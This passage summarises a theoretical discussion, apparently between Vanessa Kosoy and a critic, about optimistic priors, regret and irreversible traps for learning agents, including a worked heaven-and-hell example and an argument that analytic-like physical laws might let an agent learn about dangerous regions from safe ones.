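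In response, Kosoy sketched an optimistic prior, which lowers the weight of every hypothesis under which the agent would have high regret. It multiplies the ordinary weight by e^(−β · regret), where β sets the degree of optimism. The regret depends on the agent's behaviour, which in turn depends on the prior, so the two have to be consistent with each other. The critic called this a hack, because the agent assumes that things will turn out well without any theory of why. The heaven-and-hell pair supports the objection. Let β be 10, measure regret per step, and give both environments the same ordinary weight. An agent that chooses A then has a regret of 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, so it is 99.995% certain that A leads to heaven. An agent that chooses B is just as certain about B. Neither has any evidence. (This calculation is not in the discussion.)

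The critic preferred to start from known features of the physical world. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, causes act locally, and most effects eventually fade. Small things can serve as models of large ones, as a city can for a nation. When a small change has large, predictable effects, as in a computer, some agent has usually designed the system and understands it.

Kosoy agreed with much of this. In her reading, several of these features mean that the environment is effectively reversible as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power to it and the sun keeps supplying energy. This would explain why people have survived their experiments so far, but it gives no assurance about a much more powerful agent. She also worried that the argument could be circular, because saying that people always know enough about a trap before they reach it may just be assuming that the prior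 is learnable.

One of her suggestions avoids this circularity. She suggests that the laws of nature may resemble analytic functions, whose values in a small region determine their values everywhere else. An agent could then learn about dangerous places by studying safe ones. A universal prior does not allow this inference, because a program can contain an "if" clause that changes the rules just outside the region the agent has studied.
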